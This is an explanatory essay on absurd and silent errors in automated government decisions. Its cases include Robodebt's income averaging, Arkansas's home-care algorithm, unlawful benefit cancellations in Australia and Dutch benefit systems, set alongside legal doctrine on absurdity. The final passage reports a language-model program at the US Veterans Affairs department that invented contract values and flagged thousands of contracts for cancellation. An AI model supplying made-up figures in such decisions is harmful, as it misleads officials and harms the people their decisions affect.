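# Absurd Outcomes in Automated Administrative Decisions: Why Oversight Matters as Well as Accuracy

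## Software that makes administrative decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person's rights, money, care or status. Tax offices use such systems to assess returns, benefit agencies use them to work out who gets paid and how much, and police forces use them to fine speeding drivers. Few of these systems are new. Australian government agencies have used automated decision-making (ADM) since 2001, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*, and some 275 public bodies in the state of New South Wales reported using such systems in 2023. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) reports that the UK government has used at least 55 such systems.

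Such counts depend on the definition used. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards use a broad one, which covers programs that summarise information so that an official can pick an option, programs that recommend a single outcome, and programs that reach a decision and carry it out alone. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, excludes software that aids officials without effectively replacing their decision. The phrase "largely determines" falls somewhere between the two definitions. It matters in practice because a result can carry the name of an official who had little chance to change it.

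### One claim, from birth to payment

Child benefit in the Netherlands is a useful example because it is very simple. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how a claim begins. Parents register a birth with their municipality, whose records go into a national population database, and the child gets a unique number. The database then sends the details to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit, which has not yet had to ask the parents for anything.

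By now the family's situation has been coded as a set of fields in a record. This step gets little attention, yet a fact that has no field is lost here, before any rule can apply to it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), two of the same scholars, had already warned in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that facts that matter for justice in a single case can disappear when an agency turns a paper process into a digital one.

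The software then fills in an application and the parents check it, which is all they do in a standard case. Next, the software applies the scheme's rules to the fields and issues a decision. In 2014 it decided 77% of cases this way. Civil servants handled the rest, either because the software had flagged a possible fraud risk or because the database held too little information about an international aspect of the case, such as a birth abroad.

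Most systems finish by sending a notice to the person concerned, but the child benefit system does not always do so. When a child turns 6 or 12, the software changes the amount, and the parents see the decision only if they ask for it. The child benefit decision also goes to another agency, which pays a means-tested supplement to some of the same families. That agency's computers start preparing the supplement application as soon as the decision arrives.

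This is quick and, for most families, pleasant, but an early mistake can carry through to later decisions. Zouridis and colleagues found that agencies mostly took in each other's data without checking its substance and relied on citizens to report errors. In the systems they looked at, once a wrong decision had become a code in a record, staff sometimes could not delete it and could only attach a note saying the code was inaccurate. Even the agencies' IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process, because programmers had been adding to the software for years.

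### Four ways of reaching a result

The child benefit program works by fixed rules. Somebody wrote the conditions in advance, and the software checks the fields against them. Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess welfare claims, works the same way. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "business rule engine", a program that holds the text of the welfare law as coded conditions that legal experts have checked.

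A scoring formula assigns points to each answer or measurement, and the total determines the outcome. Australia's disability pension moved toward this approach in the 1990s. Applicants had previously needed to show that they were 85% incapable of work. Bednarz and Zalnieriute (2023) recount in *Automated States* that the test became a minimum score on tables rating types of impairment, which shifted the focus from the individual applicant to people with that class of impairment in general. Australia's disability insurance agency later wanted to go further and use assessment scores to generate one of 400 template funding packages, but it shelved the plan in July 2021.

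To build a learned model, a program analyzes a large set of past cases and finds the combination of facts that best predicts some outcome, so nobody writes the conditions or the points. The employment service in Flanders uses a learned model to estimate which jobseekers will stay unemployed for a long time. One study of this model found that people born outside the country were 2.6 times more likely than others to be wrongly classified as high-risk.

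The border between scoring and learning is blurred, because the weights in what looks like a scoring formula can come from data. Australia sorts jobseekers with the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, which its developers built with logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI. The method uses past cases to fit a weight to each fact about a person, adds up the weighted facts into a sum z, and converts the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z).

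Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read documents that the other kinds of software cannot, such as letters, doctors' reports and assessors' notes. The British government has tested one for answering questions on its website and piloted another for analysing responses to public consultations, but neither job involves deciding a person's claim. Regulators are nonetheless preparing for language models to be used in such decisions. Australia's privacy regulator consulted on new disclosure rules in May 2026, and its made-up test cases included generative AI that recommends whether someone is eligible for aged care, according to IDM's *OAIC Opens Seeks Input on Automated Decision-Making*.

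Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards seem right to argue that systems get harder to understand as one moves from rules to statistics to machine learning to language models. But many of the best-known failures involved simple rules. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised 794,000 unfounded debts against benefit recipients, relied on averaging. In the US state of Arkansas, an app that verified paid carers' hours recorded a breach if the carer crossed a boundary line, even to run an errand or to leave the property with the disabled client.

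### Where the people are

A person can oversee such a system in one of three roles. A "human in the loop" approves each case before the result takes effect. A "human on the loop" monitors the software as it issues results and can step in. A "human in command" oversees the whole system, including whether to use it at all, for which cases, with what settings, and when to switch it off. One agency may well have people in all three roles.

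People in these roles see very different amounts. An official in the loop has, or should have, the file open. Someone on the loop sees whatever the system shows. At the Dutch tax office, the computer decides roughly 90% of 11 million returns a year and preset risk rules select the rest for officials, who therefore never see a return that is wrong in a way the rules don't cover. A person in command may see no cases at all. Australian statutes often specify who holds this position. The government's legislative drafters, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), typically provide that an automated system's decision counts in law as the decision of a nominated person, usually the minister or a senior official.

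Software can advise officials or make the decision itself, and the type of technology does not determine which. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, employment services give caseworkers a profiling tool but leave them in ultimate control. Australia uses the same general type of tool for jobseekers, but Bednarz and Zalnieriute report that caseworkers there have little scope to override the band it assigns. Assessors who use Australia's aged care assessment tool may not change its results at all.

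Oversight depends on caseworkers' working conditions as well as their formal power to disagree. According to the Dutch city's public register of algorithms, the caseworker, not Avola, has the final say. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation, who took part in the study by de Troya and colleagues, pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers exercise that power. They might be short of time, and might have to justify in writing to quality-assurance staff any departure from the software's recommendation. If rejecting the software's advice makes things harder for caseworkers, the software is already partly making the decision. This is one reason why legal definitions that depend on whether a decision is "solely" automated have proved awkward.

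### From the official's desk to the designer's

The standard account of how governments came to automate administrative decisions is a 2002 article by Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration. They started from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals with citizens face to face and has real discretion over what they get. Bovens and Zouridis argued that these officials were disappearing from large agencies that process cases in bulk, and that their discretion had moved to the people who design the software.

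Their main case was student grants. For decades Dutch grant officials knew many of their students, telephoned them to ask how they were getting on, and judged each application on the individual's circumstances. The results could be generous or arbitrary. Officials gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded the student could pay for his own education.

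The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating each step required it to standardise the one before. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decision, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law set out the assessment in elaborate detail. After that, clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. Once applicants began to enter their own data, even the clerks became unnecessary, leaving a system-level bureaucracy of designers, managers, a help desk, and a few lawyers to handle complaints.

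Speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990, a police officer, then a prosecutor, and if necessary a judge could each ask why the driver had been speeding and whether it had endangered anyone. Since then, a camera has read the licence plate and a central office has sent out a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances. Prosecutors used to be able to lower the fine if a driver could prove that a traffic sign had been missing, but the law no longer allowed this under the new system.

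The designers in such an agency settle cases before they arrive by choosing a definition for each vague term in the statute. That definition then governs every claim that depends on the term. The choice can be wrong, as when the designers of the student finance system built in a reading of the rules on travel expenses that the administrative court later rejected. An official who misreads a rule gets some files wrong, but the same misreading in software affects every file of that kind in exactly the same way.

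Later research has mostly supported the thesis, with some amendments. *Understanding data professionals in the police* (Fest, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) found that data specialists in the Dutch police do exercise discretion, and that their awareness of public values often does not lead to responsible practice. But frontline discretion has lasted better than the 2002 article implied. Caseworkers in Ontario regained much of theirs by developing complicated workarounds for rigid welfare software, and Zouridis and colleagues accept that staff can still steer a result by choosing what to enter. This kind of discretion is hidden, which is arguably worse than having it in the open.

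Bovens and Zouridis also limited their original thesis to agencies that apply if/then laws to thousands of similar cases. They thought such laws were easy to turn into code, unlike laws that list interests for an official to weigh, and they left open whether anything similar would happen in work like nursing or teaching. Australia has since moved to automate decisions in both areas. Its aged care tool classifies people by their need for care, and in 2026 the government put forward a disability insurance bill that would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* explained that this term covers the exercise of discretion and judgement.

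### Why governments automate

Agencies automated these decisions more because of heavy caseloads and pressure on spending than through carelessness. The Dutch tax office handles 11 million returns each year, and the child benefit agency had just under 2 million claimants in 2014. No government will hire enough officials to consider each of those files carefully, and street-level agencies never had enough staff to do so either. Carney, who criticizes much of what followed, names efficiency and spending restraint as a key driver in Australia. Automation also benefits families who get child benefit without having to fill in a form.

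Consistency is the better argument for automation. The student whose grant depended on whether an official looked out of the window at the right moment had no real right to it. A program's decision would not depend on the car outside or on who sews. Australia planned to score disability applicants for a similar reason, because those who could obtain a good file of recent medical reports were doing better than those who could not. Automation can also protect quality when budgets fall. In the Australian benefits agency, early decision software guarded against the worse errors as the agency cut staff and lost experienced people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide from the office that handles complaints against Australian federal agencies, accepts that well-designed systems can improve both quality and efficiency.

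Some evidence suggests that people are the weak point. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 finding that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where software supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where it supported only part, because civil servants relied on it too heavily for the rest. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that partial automation might be the worst of the three arrangements.

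The same two authors who called the system-level agency the high point of rational legal authority also warned that rigid automation could produce "absurd or downright hazardous situations". They wanted hardship clauses, which allow an exception when a rule bears unfairly on someone, and a guarantee that a member of staff would look at a citizen's individual situation on request. Both proposals would restore a little of the human judgement that automation had removed, along with its costs and its potential for favouritism. An agency with a good program and a long queue of claims can fairly ask why people should still be able to overrule the software if it is accurate enough.

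## What makes an outcome absurd rather than merely wrong

An outcome is absurd if a competent person who knows the facts of the case and the purpose of the rule would reject it at once. For example, any nurse would reject a care assessment that scored an amputee as having no foot problems, because she knows that the foot is missing and that the assessment is meant to determine how much help the patient needs. But someone who read only the completed form would see a consistent set of answers.

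The words "at once" separate an absurd outcome from a silent error, which is a wrong result plausible enough that nobody thinks to question it. A pension that is nine dollars a fortnight too low is a silent error. Over twenty years it may well cost the pensioner more than an absurd decision that someone corrects within a week.

Other results, such as the fixed Dutch speeding fine, are harsh because lawmakers accepted that they would be. A result can also be surprising but right. The Dutch grants chief who judged a student by his car would have been astonished if a computer had given the student a full grant. The computer might have been right, since the car could have belonged to a friend.

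### Absurd results in law before computers

Lawyers were arguing about absurd results long before computers existed. Their favourite example is a law of Bologna, discussed by the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, that imposed the severest punishment on anyone who drew blood in the streets. A surgeon opened a vein to treat a person who had fallen down in a fit, and on a literal reading he had committed the crime. Pufendorf reported the judgment that the law did not apply to the surgeon. *Absurdity and the Limits of Literalism* (Dougherty, 1994) opens with a passage that pairs this story with an English one, about a statute that made it a felony to break out of prison. Judges held that the statute did not cover a prisoner who escaped because the prison was on fire.

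The passage comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Kirby*, an 1868 case with a similar problem. A Kentucky sheriff had boarded a steamboat with warrants to arrest a man named Farris, whom a grand jury had indicted for murder. Farris was carrying the mail, and federal prosecutors charged the sheriff under an act that fined anyone who knowingly and wilfully obstructed it. The court held that the arrest did not count as obstruction under the act. It reasoned that legislators must have intended exceptions to general words that would otherwise lead to "injustice, oppression, or an absurd consequence".

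Whether the outcome in the Bologna story is absurd depends on what the law was for. If its purpose was to stop brawls, as most people assume, a case against the surgeon would have been absurd. If the authorities worried about blood polluting the streets, it would have been harsh, but not absurd. Law and Religion Forum's *Blood in Bologna* (2013) points out that canon law in many places let priests practise as physicians but not as surgeons, since shedding blood would defile them even when they did it to heal. People can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about whether the outcome is absurd, because they have different purposes in mind.

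American courts turned the idea into the absurdity doctrine, which allows a court to ignore a statute's plain words when they would require an absurd outcome in a particular situation (Dougherty, quoted in Prakash, 2026). Manning (2003) explains the reasoning in *The Absurdity Doctrine*. Legislators have limited time and foresight, so general language sometimes covers cases they never imagined. If the result offends values that nearly everyone in the society shares, judges infer that the legislators cannot have intended it.

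Manning thinks this inference is unsafe because an odd phrase may have been a compromise needed to pass the bill, for reasons no judge can now discover. A court that corrects the phrase may be undoing that compromise and writing a law the legislature never agreed to. Staszewski (2006), in *Avoiding Absurdity*, replies that the doctrine protects fairness and equal treatment while intruding less than more aggressive forms of judicial review. He adds that Manning's own method ends up relying on the same principles. Huang (2024), in *Rationalizing "Absurdity"*, wants to keep the doctrine but narrow it, so that a court faced with an ambiguous text avoids a reading only if its foreseeable effects would not plausibly serve any legitimate aim of government.

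Manning's objection has less force against correcting software than against correcting statutes. Members of parliament rarely bargain over which fields a form will have or how a programmer will define a vague term, so changing those choices doesn't undo a deal. But where parliament has enacted the formula itself, an official who departs from its result departs from the law, and Manning's objection applies in full.

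English law has a related test for officials' decisions. In *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947), the owners of a cinema challenged a town corporation that had let them open on Sundays on condition that no child under fifteen came in, even with a parent. They argued that the condition was unreasonable, and lost. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, held that judges could step in only if a decision was so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. Proving that, he said, "would require something overwhelming". His example, taken from an earlier judge, was a teacher dismissed because she had red hair.

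Under the definition, an outcome is absurd only if competent people generally would reject it, whatever any one of them prefers. In the cinema case, Lord Greene insisted that his own view of children at Sunday films was irrelevant because honest and sincere people disagreed about it. Software can make two opposite mistakes, illustrated by the cases of the red-haired teacher and the Bologna surgeon. The teacher's employer counted a fact that had nothing to do with teaching, while a literal reading of the Bologna law left out the one fact that explained why the surgeon had drawn blood.

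Lord Greene set a high standard for courts to overturn the town's decision partly because Parliament had given the town, not the courts, the power to decide. That reason for restraint does not apply to an official checking the results of her own agency's software.

### Four test cases

Suppose a claimant earns one dollar more than the income limit and gets nothing. A competent official who understands why the scheme has a fixed limit would call the result harsh but let it stand, even though it can look absurd because a dollar makes no real difference to how poor anyone is. A limit has to fall somewhere, and whoever set it knew that some people would land just beyond it. The official might well reject the result if the extra dollar were interest on the agency's own late payment, because then the agency's delay would have decided the case.

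Suppose a benefit goes to parents who live with their child, and the form has no place to record that the child is in hospital in another city with the mother at the bedside. Software that stopped her payment would have applied its rule correctly to the information it had. The outcome would still be absurd, for the same reason as in Bologna. An auditor who compared the software's output with its input would find nothing wrong, so recognising the absurdity takes someone who also knows about the family's situation.

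A sound forecast does not become absurd because the public dislikes it. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early example. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each man a point for every favourable fact and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Many people object to deciding parole this way, perhaps with good reason, but their objection applies even when the sum is right about a man. Refusing parole to the six low scorers who stayed out of trouble would have been a mistake, but not an absurd one unless someone knew a fact that set them apart from the other 19.

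Finally, suppose that a program rounds a figure down halfway through a calculation and every payment comes out forty cents short. People could find the error by redoing the sum, but they would not reject the payment on sight. This is a silent error, even if it affects a million people.

### The broken leg

Huang records that critics of the legal doctrine consider judges' ideas of what is absurd subjective and inconsistent. This complaint is at least as serious outside court, where an official may find an outcome absurd simply because he is not used to it or would rather not accept it. The Dutch officials who counted a girl's sewing against her, for example, might well have found an equal grant ridiculous.

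Research on prediction supports this objection. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl concluded that a formula would never predict worse than an expert when both have the same information and there are only a few possible outcomes. Burgess had already compared his points with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists thought a man unlikely to violate parole, one was right 85% of the time and the other 80%. When they thought a violation likely, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. The points were right 86% of the time for men rated unlikely to violate parole and 51% for those rated likely to, and they also covered the men about whom the psychiatrists were uncertain.

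Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion. According to Recht, one from 2000 covered 136 predictions and found that mechanical methods were ahead of human judgement by at least five percentage points in 46% of them and roughly level with it in 48%. Human judgement was substantially better in less than 6%. In a review of 48 predictions from 2006, 52% favoured statistics and 10% favoured the clinician. An expert's feeling that a formula has got a case wrong is therefore weak evidence by itself.

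Meehl gave the best-known reply to his own finding. A table of past behaviour gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that will rightly put the chance near zero, even without statistics on professors with broken legs.

Recht sets out the mathematics of how the formula can win on average and still be badly wrong about the broken leg. A formula must give the same prediction, p, to all cases with the same recorded facts. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let the penalty for each prediction be (p − y)², so lower is better. If the event happens in a fraction q of those cases, setting p equal to q gives the lowest average penalty. Suppose the table covers 1,000 Fridays, and Glotz went to the movies on 900 of them and had a broken leg on ten of the others. A formula with no column for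 broken legs predicts 0.9 every time, and its average penalty is 0.09. Adding the column reduces the average only to about 0.08, but it reduces the penalty on the ten broken-leg Fridays from 0.81 to zero.

But Meehl also argued that when a clinician says a case is different, someone should count how often she has been right when she said so before, and ignore her if the table has done better. This is fair, and it suggests how to tell a sound judgement of absurdity from a prejudice. The person who objects to the prediction about Glotz can name the fact that the table lacks, and anyone can see how it bears on a trip to the cinema, but someone who says only that a result feels wrong gives others nothing to check.

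The test will not expose a prejudice that every competent person of the time holds. The Dutch grant officials could name a fact too, and colleagues who shared their assumptions about girls might have agreed that it mattered. But stating the fact at least lets someone outside the office dispute its relevance.

Meehl's result also covers less of public administration than it may seem to. He compared experts and formulas that had the same information, but a nurse at the bedside knows things that the form cannot record. Many administrative decisions are also not forecasts. Whether a person owes the state money depends on the law and that person's own records, not on the average debt of similar people.

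### From one absurd result to silent errors

Software applies the same rule to every case of the same kind, so an absurd result is evidence of a fault that may also be causing errors nobody notices. The mother at the hospital bedside complains because she loses her whole payment. If the same program reduces payments for shorter absences, a father whose child spends every other week in hospital may get a sum that looks about right and never learn that it is too low.

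A court case from Estonia shows how many people such a fault can affect. *Case 3* (Zußner, 2026), which compares how several legal systems would treat a faulty recruitment algorithm, includes Katrin Nyman-Metcalf's account of a 2023 judgment on school placements. The authority appeared to have placed pupils according to what suited the schools, such as an even spread of numbers, when it should have considered what suited the child. Nyman-Metcalf argues that if an authority sets the task wrongly, the result will also be wrong. If the aim was wrong for one pupil, it was wrong for all of them, including those whose families saw no reason to object.

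The inference from an absurd outcome to other, unnoticed errors is strongest when many cases share the cause, such as a definition, a missing field or a proxy (a quantity the software uses in place of the one specified in law). It is also stronger when the same fault can cause both small and large errors. For example, an assessment of care hours can be wrong by two hours or by forty, but only the forty-hour error will shock anyone. The number of unnoticed errors depends on what share of the affected cases look absurd, and a single case doesn't show that share.

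An absurd result does not always mean that other errors are going unnoticed. If a clerk typed 1935 instead of 1953, the mistake affects only one person's record. If a program rejected everyone born on 29 February, its results would be absurd, but every error would be obvious. Professor Glotz is another exception, because the table's lack of a column for legs hardly affects its predictions for all the other Fridays. An agency that has never seen an absurd result may still have software that makes errors, all of which look plausible.

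People often take this inference too far. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants initially trusted an automated aid. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. With an explanation, they relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. An official who finds an absurd result therefore needs to trace its cause, even if she has a reassuring explanation, and then pull the files of other people the cause could have affected, including those who never complained.

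## How software that works as built produces absurd outcomes

Software can produce an absurd result while doing what its designers asked, because of a choice somebody made before the first case arrived. The tests pass and the logs look normal. This kind of problem is harder to fix than a bug, which nobody defends and which programmers can usually fix once they know about it.

### A yearly figure for a fortnightly question

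Australia pays unemployment benefit by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office's records, however, show what people earned over a whole year. The Department of Human Services used Robodebt to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight, in place of the fortnightly figures that the law required.

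An invented example shows how this creates a debt from nothing. A woman is out of work for the first half of the financial year and claims benefit for 13 fortnights, during which she earns nothing. In January she finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Assume that a claimant can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then loses 60 cents for each further dollar. For a fortnight's earnings x above A$150, the benefit falls by

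r(x) = 0.6 × (x − 150),

and for lower earnings it does not fall at all. She earned nothing while on benefit, so she was entitled to every payment in full.

The software has no record of her fortnightly earnings, only a total of A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that level her benefit should have fallen by 0.6 × 850 = A$510 a fortnight, so the alleged overpayment over 13 fortnights is A$6,630.

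The tax office has her exact annual income, the agency has the right dates for her claim, and the software has applied the taper correctly. But anyone who knew that she started work in January would reject the result.

Averaging works for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight, as many salaried employees do, but it seldom works for the people the department was checking, who moved on and off unemployment benefit.

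The same division also produces debts that look plausible. Suppose another woman on benefit earns A$300 a fortnight from casual shifts and reports all of it, and the agency correctly takes A$90 off each payment. Halfway through the year she gets more shifts, earns A$500 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her average for the year is A$400, which would mean a reduction of A$150, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$60 a fortnight, or A$780 over the half-year she claimed. She may well assume she made mistakes on a few forms and pay money she doesn't owe.

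Averaging can also understate real overpayments. A man who earned A$400 a fortnight while on benefit for half the year, reported none of it, and earned nothing in the other half was overpaid A$1,950. The software averages his earnings to A$200 a fortnight and calculates a debt of only A$390. The method charges an honest claimant A$6,630 and a dishonest one a fifth of what he owes, so it is not a good way to recover money either.

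Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication, reported that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. That is an average of roughly A$2,200 for each of the scheme's 794,000 debts. Critics were loudly attacking the scheme by the end of 2016, but the department kept raising debts based on averages alone for almost three more years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging.

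A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a summary by APRA, the country's prudential regulator. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, wrote in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that averaging without other evidence was "patently unreliable". In her overall verdict, quoted in the Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, she said that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

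The commission also blamed the automation itself. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" at the outset was a key factor in the harm. A clerk dividing by 26 by hand would get the same wrong answer, but with the woman's file open, the clerk would see that her claim stopped in the middle of the year and might ask why before sending a bill. The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

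A proxy need not involve arithmetic. For years the US government checked air passengers against its No Fly List by comparing names, a proxy for identity. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) reports that the crude matching could not tell similar names apart and caught thousands of people, including military veterans, government officials and toddlers. Check-in staff can see that a match is absurd when the passenger is a toddler, but they have no reason to doubt it when he is a forty-year-old man who merely shares a suspect's name.

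### The missing foot

The amputee whose assessment recorded no foot problems lived in Arkansas and was one of many disabled residents who relied on the state for home care. Nurses used to judge how many hours of care each resident needed. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced their judgment with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, hoping to save money.

According to Colin Lecher's 2018 investigation for The Verge, an assessor still visited and asked a long list of questions. The software then used about 60 of the answers, such as those about fever, weight loss and ventilator use, to place the person in a category with a set number of hours.

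When software sorts people into categories, a single answer can greatly change the help they get. Suppose one category gives 35 hours of help a week to anyone with at least one condition from a list, and the next category down gives 25. A person with exactly one of those conditions loses ten hours if the assessor leaves that box blank. A nurse who thought the person needed slightly less help could have taken off an hour or two, but the categories don't allow such small changes.

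The answer about the amputee's feet was literally true, because a missing foot has no sores, swelling or infection. Calo and Citron report that the system cut his hours because of that answer.

Software can also mishandle a fact that has its own field. Lecher reported that the software coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours of care. He also found that the vendor had installed a version that did not account for problems caused by diabetes. These were ordinary bugs, whereas the question about feet worked as its designers intended, but the people who lost their carers had no way to tell the difference.

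In a state court lawsuit, residents with profound physical disabilities alleged that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43%. A cut of that size would take someone from 40 hours a week to about 23. Calo and Citron write that nearly half of recipients were left worse off, and that severely disabled people spent hours alone without access to food, a toilet or medicine.

A cut in care is weak evidence of an absurd outcome by itself. The nurses may have been more generous to some patients than to others, and a state may decide to spend less on care. The amputee's case is stronger evidence because the cut came from treating a missing foot as a healthy one, which makes no sense however much the state should spend.

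Officials could not defend the results because, as they admitted while testifying in a federal case in October 2016, they did not know how the system worked. The algorithm's creators and the software vendor could not, or would not, explain it either. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners conceded that they had missed errors the residents' side had found, and that in many instances they had lacked the expertise to find them. An agency that does not know which answers produced a person's hours cannot tell whether a low figure reflects a modest need or a badly worded question.

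A federal court ordered the agency to stop using the system, according to Calo and Citron. In the separate state case, a circuit court temporarily barred the department from reducing the residents' hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), agreeing that the residents faced irreparable harm and were likely to succeed in their challenge to the rule that had introduced the algorithm.

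The court also held that the plaintiffs did not have to exhaust the department's appeal procedure before suing. An appeal might have restored one man's hours without changing the question about feet for the next amputee. But a judgment in one state does not bind other states. Calo and Citron noted in 2020 that New York was still using the algorithm that had failed in Arkansas. Idaho had commissioned its own tool for home care budgets, which also cut people's hours sharply without a meaningful explanation and was challenged in court.

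### One word in a statute

Software that is correct when an agency installs it can become wrong even if no one changes it. This happened in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which uses a large, mostly automated IT system to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments, apply for too few jobs or fail to meet other conditions of their benefit.

A jobseeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, interviews the person to check whether they can meet the requirements. If it finds that they can, they enter the "penalty zone", where the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two. The third ends the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

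Until April 2022, an official dealing with a third failure had to decide only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person had none, the official recorded the failure and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. This was severe, but the statute provided that the government "must" cancel it.

Parliament then replaced "must" with "may". After that, officials had to consider the jobseeker's circumstances and decide whether cancellation was appropriate. The memorandum accompanying the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day. But the computer kept cancelling payments as soon as an official recorded a failure. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that officials never considered whether cancellation was appropriate, and that the cancellations were unlawful.

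The mistake began with the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which had asked for the new wording and believed it brought the statute into line with existing practice. The department told Services Australia that it did not want to change any processes. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. They met four days later, and Services Australia raised no further concerns. Within the employment department, policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how much of the process was automated, while the lawyers assumed that policy staff understood the implications of the new wording.

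Both agencies had quality checks, but none caught the problem. Staff tested the software against the department's business rules and checked decisions against the law as they understood it, and automatic cancellations passed both checks. To find the error, the agencies needed to check whether their rules still matched the statute. Nobody did this until September 2023, when outside lawyers noticed the discrepancy while advising the department on something else. The department took almost ten more months to stop the cancellations.

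A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), counted 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. Most unemployed people on the benefit get between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, so a four-week cancellation cost them roughly A$1,400 to A$1,700.

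Few of these cancellations would have looked absurd to someone reading the file, because the person had broken the rules at least three times and had no accepted excuse. A reader would need to know both the new law and something about the person's life to see what was wrong.

An unlawful decision can still have the same result as a lawful one, and the department's review gives a rough idea of how often that happened. The department chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, or about two in three. The true share who would have kept their payment could be higher, because reviewers also turned people down where the file did not show that they had lost out, or lower, if reviewers working after a public scandal gave people the benefit of the doubt.

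The same system also had ordinary bugs. Two kept 1,165 jobseekers in the penalty zone for too long. Fixing them created a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people. The consulting firm Deloitte examined the software in 2025 and concluded that it could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions.

The total number of people affected by the framework's faults is disputed. The Point (2026) reports an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, that about 310,000 people had their payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024, far more than the Ombudsman's figure of 964. Much of the gap seems to come from a different provision, under which people lost their payment if they did not get back in touch within four weeks. The Ombudsman has acknowledged concerns about that provision, but its figure does not include those cases.

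Repairing the process has taken longer than changing the word. In August 2026, Duggan, the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations for repeated failures would stay on hold until the department had safeguards in place. The government has committed to human involvement in key parts of the process. The department says two other parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026, including cancellations for not getting back in touch. It expects the rest to follow in early 2027.

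Software can also enforce rules that no legislature passed. Calo and Citron describe a Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules the state had never put through public consultation. It ended medical cover for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law, and it required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars. In both Colorado and Australia, officials assumed the software matched the law, and the software, rather than the law, determined what happened to people.

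### A plausible answer where the record is silent

A program that works by fixed rules may lack the decisive fact but does not generate a false one, whereas a language model can generate a "fact" that is in none of the documents it reads.

In early 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was looking for contracts to cancel. An engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used a language model to judge from the text of each contract whether the VA could do without it. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined the code and published its findings in June 2025.

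The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or a few pages, from which to extract the contract's value and other details. The model put more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The program labelled more than 2,000 contracts as ones the department could cancel.

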